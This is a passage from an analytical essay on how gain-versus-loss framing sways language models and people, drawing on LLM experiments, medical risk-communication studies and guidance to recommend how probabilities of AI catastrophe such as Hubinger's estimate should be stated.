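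| Version of the question | Recommendation changed with the original wording | Average rise in risk rating with negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | 34.20% | 0.36 |
| One figure, with the instruction | 22.83% | 0.15 |
| Both figures | 6.68% | −0.01 |

The method almost guarantees the good result in the last row. It turns the positive and negative versions of a question into the same sentence, so the model receives identical text, and only random variation can make its answers differ. The 6.68 percent is about the same as the rate at which the models gave different answers to the same question.

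The result does not show that models weigh two figures sensibly. The combined sentence put the positive outcome first, and the researchers did not test the reverse order. They also acknowledge that consistent advice is not necessarily good advice, since most of their scenarios have no correct answer.

The remedy is still useful because it doesn't rely on the model to correct itself. The instruction relied on that and removed only about a third of the changes. But whoever rewrites the question has to state the complement correctly, or the model's advice will be consistent but based on a false claim.

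### Does more information help?

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether models rely less on the wording when they can read more about their options. The four scenarios resemble the disease problem. In each, a safe option saves a third of what is at stake (600 people, 600 machines, 600 hectares or $600,000), and a gamble saves either everything or nothing. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards.

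The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the outcomes were gains:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

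The researchers counted an effect as small only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard. The models were still clearly swayed in 10 combinations, and the results for the other 6 were inconclusive. A second analysis, which gave some scenarios more weight, raised the number of small effects from 2 to 6.

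Even the improvements may have little to do with better judgment. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the one about the worst case. The models already chose the safe option almost every time when the outcomes were gains, so anything that made them more cautious would shrink the gap. Going from no cards to two also changed the format of the prompt.

In the study, 198 Penn State students chose how many cards to open. When they opened none or one, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time for gains and 49 percent for losses. When they opened more, their choices did not clearly differ between gains and losses. This cannot show that information protects people from framing, because every student saw the gain scenarios first, each topic appeared in only one frame, and the students who opened more cards may have been more interested to begin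 with.

Wording seems to matter less when models answer from medical evidence. Yun and colleagues gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Answers to opposite questions agreed about the evidence 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for two answers to the same positive question. Changing the wording had a small effect, and most of the disagreement would have occurred without it. The effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several messages.

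### Familiar problems

With cards available, almost all of the remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". This scenario closely resembles the original disease problem, which textbooks and papers have reprinted for decades. The models may have been repeating a pattern from their training data, or the mention of deaths may have mattered in itself.

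*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about well-known problems. It tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability for the risky option by about 34 points in the original version of a problem, but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version. Jev's choices hardly changed. It chose the certain option every time in the edited version and in all but 15 of 1,000 answers to the original. Whether Jev is swayed by the wording therefore depends on which version of the problem a researcher uses and which output they record.

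### Do reasoning models resist the wording?

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly. They cite *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models and 360 people, as evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among the reasoning models, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved like a separate, conversational group. The rest were versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo, and comparisons among these suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for the difference between the groups.

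However, the gain and loss versions in this experiment do not describe the same outcomes. One problem is a choice between an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. Its loss version is a choice between an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. On average, the gamble wins $4,000 in the first version and loses $4,000 in the second, so someone who cares only about averages should take it in the first and refuse it in the second. Ge and colleagues count that switch as consistent, and the reasoning models usually made it.

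This shows that reasoning models, unlike the conversational models, treat gains and losses of money symmetrically. It does not show that they would respond the same way to "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die", because those phrases describe the same outcome, while winning and losing money are different outcomes. This distinction may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro appears steady in this experiment but changed its advice in a third of the cases that Zhang and colleagues gave it.

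The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in these experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They were at least a generation behind the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Current models may be less swayed by wording, but the results don't firmly support that assumption. In the advice study, GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest models, was by far the most easily swayed, but GPT-5 changed its recommendations more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

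### How models word risks for readers

These experiments all test how models respond to a frame. There is much less evidence about the frames that models pass on to users. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews. The summaries changed the tone of the original in 21.86 percent of cases, mostly to or from neutral, so a summary can alter a frame without anyone asking for it. However, the models were small or old even in 2025, another model judged the tone, and a change of tone is not the same as a change from a death rate to a survival rate.

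Readers may then adopt the model's errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed an AI's wrong medical suggestions less often when they had read how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right.

Models also give their own estimates of catastrophic risk. Kauk asked 241 of them for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, and the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median among AI researchers. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Someone who consults several chatbots could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus among experts. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources, so the 10 percent figure probably reflects what people have published.

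Kauk used a single English prompt that named the bad outcome, and suggests varying the wording in future studies. Asking the same models for the chance of avoiding that outcome would show whether the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. This would take only a few thousand automated queries.

None of these studies tests how models reword a probability of catastrophe. Researchers could repeatedly ask a model to explain Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent within the next decade" to someone who knows nothing about AI. They could then count how often the answers mention extinction, survival or both, how often they keep "more than" and the ten-year period, and whether any survival figure is the exact complement of Hubinger's. Reporters covering his post dropped "more than" and changed the date, and nobody has measured whether chatbots do so more or less often.

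## How should a probability of AI catastrophe be presented?

A good statement gives the chance that a named outcome will happen by a set date and the chance that it won't, and makes clear that these numbers are somebody's judgment. Giving both chances stops speakers from swaying listeners by choosing which one to present. It does not guarantee neutrality, because in some medical experiments people who saw both reacted much as if they had seen only one. Some critics would rather experts did not publish a number at all.

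### Does giving both figures cancel the effect?

Health organizations commonly recommend giving a probability in both the positive and the negative frame. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to health services in England, gives the example of a treatment that succeeds for 97 out of 100 people and fails for 3. If the two frames pull people in opposite directions, one might expect those who see both to end up in the middle.

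Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, tested this with figures from the lung cancer problem, without naming the disease. Patients who saw both survival and mortality at one month, one year and five years preferred the treatment with better short-term survival, which corresponds to radiation. Mazur and Hickam would have expected the same preference from mortality figures alone. Adding more detail changed the preference. Given figures for six dates, patients and physicians both preferred the treatment with better long-term survival, which corresponds to surgery, the option people choose most often in the survival frame.

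Mazur and Hickam used the results of earlier studies to judge which frame each preference resembled. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with people who saw only one frame. Leaving out the treatments' names may also have affected the preferences, since surgery was less popular in 1982 among participants who did not know which treatment it was. But the missing names would not explain why the preference changed when the number of dates went from three to six.

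The 2011 survey in Geneva, by Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas, tested a combined description on 1,439 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients. Each read one description of an invented trial, in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more digestive side effects. I.M. Matters gives the proportions who rated the new drug as better:

| Description of the result | Doctors | Patients |
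|---|---|---|
| 96% survive with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduces deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Mortality figures make surgery look worse because its drawback is early deaths, but they made the new drug look better because its whole advantage is that fewer people die. A fall from 6 to 4 deaths is a reduction of a third, while a rise from 94 to 96 survivors is an increase of only about 2 percent.

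People who read all three descriptions answered much like those who read only the mortality figures. Perneger and Agoritsas used the response to all three as their standard and concluded that mortality figures are the least biased single format. But one of the three was the claim that deaths fell by a third, which was by far the most persuasive on its own. Shown separately, the three descriptions persuaded an average of 71.3 percent of doctors and 69.3 percent of patients, so people who saw all three may have averaged them. If so, survival and mortality figures together, without that claim, would have persuaded only about 60 percent.

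Suppose an AI safety rule would lower the risk of extinction from 6 to 4 percent. Its supporters will probably persuade more people by saying it cuts the risk by a third than by saying it raises the chance of avoiding extinction from 94 to 96 percent. But a listener who hears only "a third" cannot tell whether the risk falls from 6 to 4 percent or from 0.06 to 0.04 percent.

In other experiments, people shown both survival and mortality figures answered more like those shown only survival figures. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, 404 first-year medical students in China rated their preference on a scale from 1 (radiation) to 6 (surgery). Those advising a patient averaged 3.41 with survival figures, 2.16 with mortality figures and 3.03 with both. The framing had no significant effect on students who imagined being the patient.

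Armstrong and colleagues' jurors also made similar choices whether they saw both kinds of curve or only survival curves. In an experiment by Peters and colleagues on adverse drug reactions, which Perneger and Agoritsas cite, responses to the combined description fell between responses to the two single frames. Giving both figures therefore has no consistent effect, and nobody can predict which figure would influence readers more if a p(doom) were stated both ways.

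### What can "neutral" mean?

The right reaction to a probability of catastrophe is not necessarily halfway between people's reactions to the survival frame and the extinction frame, so a description that is neutral in this sense can still mislead. If the extinction frame gives people an accurate sense of the danger and the survival frame makes them complacent, people whose reactions fall halfway between are still too complacent.

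Perneger and Agoritsas had a more ambitious standard in mind, the judgment people would reach after weighing all the arguments, with time to think and ask questions. They acknowledge that a sheet of paper with three figures on it is a poor substitute for such deliberation.

A more modest standard is that the wording should not depend on what the speaker wants. A campaigner and a company executive who both put the risk at 10 percent would then make the same statement: "There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 90 percent chance that it does not." Giving both numbers in a fixed order meets this standard, even if the statement still sways listeners in one direction. The order must be fixed because whichever number comes first may influence listeners more. A shared convention would also reduce information leakage, since listeners could infer less about the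 speaker's attitude from the wording.

The experiments do not show that giving both figures produces better judgments than giving one, so the main reason to give both is fairness between speakers.

### Can readers correct for the wording themselves?

Almashat and colleagues gave 102 students three medical problems and tried to remove the framing effect by having some of them list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Students who didn't make lists showed a framing effect in two of the three problems, while those who did showed none in those two.

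This is encouraging, but the groups were small. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of frame and exercise had about 25 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 28 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a sizable framing effect that remained after the exercise.

Woodhead repeated the exercise with younger and older adults. The table shows how many more percentage points of people chose surgery in the survival frame than in the mortality frame:

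| Group and format | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults, cumulative figures | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| Younger adults, interval figures | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Older adults, cumulative figures | −0.5 | 44.7 |
| Older adults, interval figures | 42.8 | 40.1 |

The effect shrank among the younger adults, but with 13 to 16 people in each frame, this could easily be chance. The exercise did not help the older adults. Woodhead noticed that many of them wrote about friends and relatives instead of the figures, for example that a neighbor had found radiation very painful. Listing reasons can only correct for the wording if the reasons are about the information given.

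The timing of the explanation may matter too. Woodhead describes an experiment by Sieck and Yates (1997) in which the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when people wrote down why their choice was a smart one before they made it. The effect remained when people only expected to explain their choice afterward. In a second problem, about a scholarship, neither method removed the effect.

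Teaching people statistics is another option. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* (2020) reports that training in probability and sampling partly reduced several framing effects among medical students and residents in Argentina. Attribute framing, the type closest to a p(doom) stated on its own, was among the hardest to eliminate.

None of these methods would help someone who glances at a headline. A p(doom) also comes without treatments to compare, so a reader would have to adapt the exercise, perhaps by writing down one reason to expect the catastrophe and one to expect that it won't happen. Until somebody shows that this works, speakers should not rely on listeners to correct for the framing.

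### What does official medical guidance recommend?

NICE's advice to health professionals covers more than framing. It recommends that they:

- give numbers where they have them, because people interpret words such as "rare" and "common" differently
- give absolute risks ("from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000") instead of relative ones ("the risk doubles")
- use natural frequencies ("10 in 100") instead of percentages
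- keep the same denominator when comparing risks, as in 7 in 100 and 20 in 100, not 1 in 14 and 1 in 5
- state the period the risk covers
- consider pictures that show the good and bad outcomes together

Some of this advice has less evidence behind it than its official status suggests. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that the committee updated recommendations from an earlier guideline, and much of the advice rests on the committee's judgment. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which set criteria for leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, also call for both frames. Their latest version drew on reviews of the evidence, but the changes also needed 66 percent agreement in each of four voting groups.

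Guidance from the Patient Information Forum, a British organization for people who produce health information, recommends giving both survival and mortality figures. It also cites a 2010 experiment by Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel in favor of leaving out redundant mortality figures, and doesn't resolve the conflict. Someone comparing several treatments may understand survival figures alone better than both sets together. Adding the probability of survival to a single p(doom) gives readers only one more number, which is little extra to take in. A forecast with five dates would need five more, and a table would be clearer than a sentence.

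*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025), a large review, finds support for existing warnings about verbal probabilities, the "1 in X" format and the biasing effects of framing. It does not find one format that is best for every purpose.

Natural frequencies are hard to apply to extinction. "10 in 100 patients" refers to people whom a hospital could count, but for an AI catastrophe there is no obvious group to count. A speaker could say "10 in 100 possible futures", but that might suggest that somebody has examined a hundred futures. The usual picture of 100 human figures with 10 shaded is even worse, because it would suggest that AI kills 10 people and spares 90.

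Frequencies may also make a risk seem larger. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports an experiment with single probabilities of side effects from medicines. In three of four scenarios, people thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies instead of percentages, and when they read a negative frame instead of a positive one. Both differences tended to be larger when the stated risk was higher. Participants estimated their own risk to be well above the numbers they had read, but the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, so they could not enter two of the stated risks, 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

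Percentages are the better format for p(doom). Most people who give an estimate already use them, and mixing formats would make estimates hard to compare, especially since the college graduates who switched to "1 in X" gave far lower answers.

### Should experts state a number at all?

Several writers objected to Hubinger's estimate within two weeks of Coxon's resignation, which *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) dates to September 8, 2026. Leaving out the number would answer only some of their objections.

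Gold objects mainly to giving a number. Epidemiologists who gave probabilities during the COVID-19 pandemic could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that technical people find such probabilities useful for comparing and updating their beliefs, but thinks the public will mistake the numbers for evidence. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage.

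Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that agreeing on a method would not help, because there are no data to put into it, and that averaging experts' hunches only produces another hunch. People accept the number because of the expert's reputation, and pay less attention to harms that AI is already causing.

In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) objects to the alarm itself. As students, Cantrill and some friends told a crowded computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the students when they admitted the prank. Cantrill concludes that experts hold the public's trust and must be most careful when they raise an alarm, because fear spreads faster than a correction. Leaving the percentage out of a warning would not answer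 this objection, since Cantrill wants evidence in proportion to the claim.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a p(doom) estimate is for. People make forecasts to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to improve decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not improve decisions. Harford describes a mainframe computer company that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a perfectly accurate p(doom) would not tell a government which dangers to prepare for.

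*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why ordinary listeners and AI researchers misunderstand each other. Most probabilities people encounter in daily life, such as rain forecasts and surgical odds, come from an established procedure, so when an expert gives a probability in their own field, listeners assume that such a procedure exists. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of losing everything at 0.05 percent and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

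"A 90 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction" suggests a calculation just as strongly as "a 10 percent chance that it does", so this form of information leakage affects both frames equally. Stating both probabilities cannot correct the false impression, and two precise-looking numbers might even strengthen it.

Valentine considers four ways to avoid misleading people, each with a drawback. The speaker can explain that no good model exists before giving the number, but people who quote it will often leave out the explanation. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids false precision but hides the estimate. The speaker can cite a survey median, which is factual but is not the speaker's own view. If the speaker calls the risk far too high but declines to give a number, listeners learn very little.

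The main reply to the critics is that listeners who are given words supply their own numbers, and Collins and Mandel's participants supplied a surprisingly high one for "unlikely". One researcher could call a 2 percent risk of extinction "serious" and another could use the same word for 40 percent. They would appear to agree, even though one estimate is 20 times the other. "Serious" also gains as much weight from an expert's reputation as a percentage does.

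Disagreements about risk can be easier to see when the probabilities are given as numbers. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, who is known for studying the accuracy of experts' forecasts. The project uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of defined disasters by set dates. These forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Killing all humans within a decade would also count as killing a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of more than 10 percent that AI kills a billion people by then. The two forecasts cannot both be right, even though they describe different outcomes and dates.

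These forecasts are also judgments, made by AI models, and the wording of a question may influence them. Their advantage is that they also cover smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People will be able to check some of those forecasts, and the results may be some evidence of how accurate the forecasts of larger disasters are.

Numbers also help with decisions. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is recruiting colleagues to work on AI safety. If they lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation needs only the size of the reduction, so someone who thinks the risk would fall from 10 to 9.9 percent gets the same answer as someone who thinks it would fall from 2 to 1.9 percent. The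 overall p(doom) matters less for choosing precautions than people often assume, although it limits how much any precaution could achieve.

The critics are right that a bare percentage misleads many listeners about where it came from. But removing the percentage also removes the easiest way to compare estimates and notice disagreements. Keeping the percentage and saying that it is a guess avoids this loss, provided that the caveat is hard to separate from the number.

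### May a speaker choose the more persuasive frame?

A speaker can openly inform people and also try to persuade them, by fairly presenting the facts they need to form their own judgment and then arguing for a policy. The ethical question is whether the speaker may also use a framing effect, which can change people's minds without giving them a reason.

Philosophers have discussed framing effects in medical consent. Chwang (2015) considers a patient who accepts a treatment with a 90 percent chance of survival but would refuse it if the doctor described it as having a 10 percent chance of death. Chwang argues that framing effects threaten consent in the same way that ignorance does, and that doctors should remove them just as they should supply missing information. Chwang rejects the view that doctors may sometimes exploit the effect for the patient's benefit. However, experimenters have not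 found a reliable way to remove the effect, which makes Chwang's solution hard to apply.

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its guidance, *Decision making and consent*, allows them to recommend a treatment if they explain their reasons, describe the alternatives and do not pressure the patient. Doctors must try to give objective information, be aware that their own preferences can influence their language, and disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

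An advocate of AI regulation has good reasons to mention extinction. The proposed rules are meant to prevent it, and a statement that mentioned only survival would hardly sound like a warning. Listeners also usually know that they are hearing from a campaigner and can allow for it. But these reasons don't justify leaving out the probability of survival. If a 10 percent risk of extinction persuades people only when they don't think of the 90 percent chance of survival, the argument depends on leaving that figure out.

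Under the GMC's guidance, doctors may withhold information that a patient needs for a decision only in very exceptional circumstances, when sharing it would cause serious harm. The possibility that the patient will be upset or refuse treatment does not count. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not use the survival frame to prevent needless panic, or avoid the word "extinction" because it might upset people or make them support regulation.

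Unlike an advocate, a developer creates the risk, expects to profit from it and exposes people to it without their agreement. It is therefore harder to justify a developer giving only a survival figure than an advocate giving only an extinction figure.

However, a speaker's interests do not always match the frame they use. Shendruk suspects that somebody benefits whenever AI insiders talk about extinction, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the latest warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning can make a company's product sound powerful. Disclosure should therefore depend on what the speaker stands to gain, whichever outcome they mention.

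An advocate should say which policy the number is meant to support, who pays for the campaign, and whether other experts' estimates are typically much lower. A developer should disclose its financial interest, the safeguards its estimate assumes, and whether its own safety staff give much higher numbers. These duties are adapted from medicine, but the comparison is imperfect because an individual listener cannot refuse the risk from AI the way a patient can refuse an operation. This difference seems to strengthen the case for disclosure, since listeners protect themselves mainly by putting pressure on governments and companies.

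### What should the statement contain?

Some recommendations follow from logic, some have experimental support, and others are a matter of judgment:

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the outcome and its exact complement | Logic |
| Give both probabilities | Experiments show that a single frame can sway people; giving both as the remedy is a judgment |
| Give a date | Logic, and medical guidance |
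| State any conditions | Logic |
| Give a number, not only a word | Experiments on how people interpret words for probability |
| Use percentages throughout and avoid "1 in X" | Experiments on health risks, and one survey comparison on extinction |
| With several dates, say that later figures include earlier ones | Experiments with the lung cancer problem |
| Say whose judgment it is and how they reached it | Judgment |

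No experiment with p(doom) has tested any of these recommendations on listeners. Those based on logic do not need such a test, because a statement without a date is incomplete and one with the wrong complement is false, however people react to them.

The outcome can be hard to specify. Benthall asks what Samuel Marks's "similarly bad outcomes" could be, since it is not obvious what would be as bad as extinction. A speaker who means permanent loss of control should say so. The cause can also be unclear. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. If somebody used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity, some listeners would count this as AI causing extinction and others would blame the person.

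Writing out the complement of a probability statement is a quick way to find out whether its outcome is too vague. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) gives Amodei's probability of "something bad happening" as 10 to 25 percent. The complement is a 75 to 90 percent chance that nothing bad happens. Amodei clearly does not believe that, so "something bad" is too vague a description of the outcome.

Even careful readers can easily misstate the time frame of an estimate. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Writing "by September 2036" would have made this mistake less likely, because a calendar date doesn't depend on when somebody reads the sentence or on whether "decade" means the next ten years or the 2020s.

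Speakers could also mention other people's estimates, such as the AI researchers' median of 5 percent, so that listeners rely less on the frame to guess what a normal figure is. Nobody has tested this, and Mazur and Hickam's results suggest that extra figures can change people's preferences in unexpected ways.

### Rewriting Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger's post ("I personally think it is >10% within the next decade") already contains more than most public estimates. Besides the ambiguity between "could" and "will", it leaves unclear what he assumed about future safeguards and how he arrived at the number. A fuller version might read:

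> I estimate a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036, and a less than 90 percent chance that it does not. I assume that companies keep developing AI at roughly the present pace, with whatever safeguards they manage to build. I reached this estimate by judgment rather than calculation, and other researchers give very different numbers. I work for Anthropic, which develops and sells AI.

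The outcome, the lower bound and the ten-year period come from Hubinger's post, and the second probability follows by subtraction. The assumption about the pace of development and the description of the method are invented to illustrate the format, since only Hubinger can say what he assumed and how he reached his estimate.

The open-ended bound is still awkward. If Hubinger had a range in mind, he could instead give, for example, a 10 to 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 70 to 90 percent chance that it does not. The range would tell listeners more and be easier to state in both frames.

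Valentine's warning about quotation also applies, because a reporter would probably keep the first sentence of the longer version and cut the rest. The most important qualification therefore belongs in that sentence:

> My guess is that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036, and a less than 90 percent chance that it does not.

A reporter could still remove "my guess is that", but only by editing the sentence. A headline has even less room. An editor who has to cut something should cut the complement before cutting the date, the bound or the word "guess", because readers can recover the complement by subtracting from 100 but can't work out the others.
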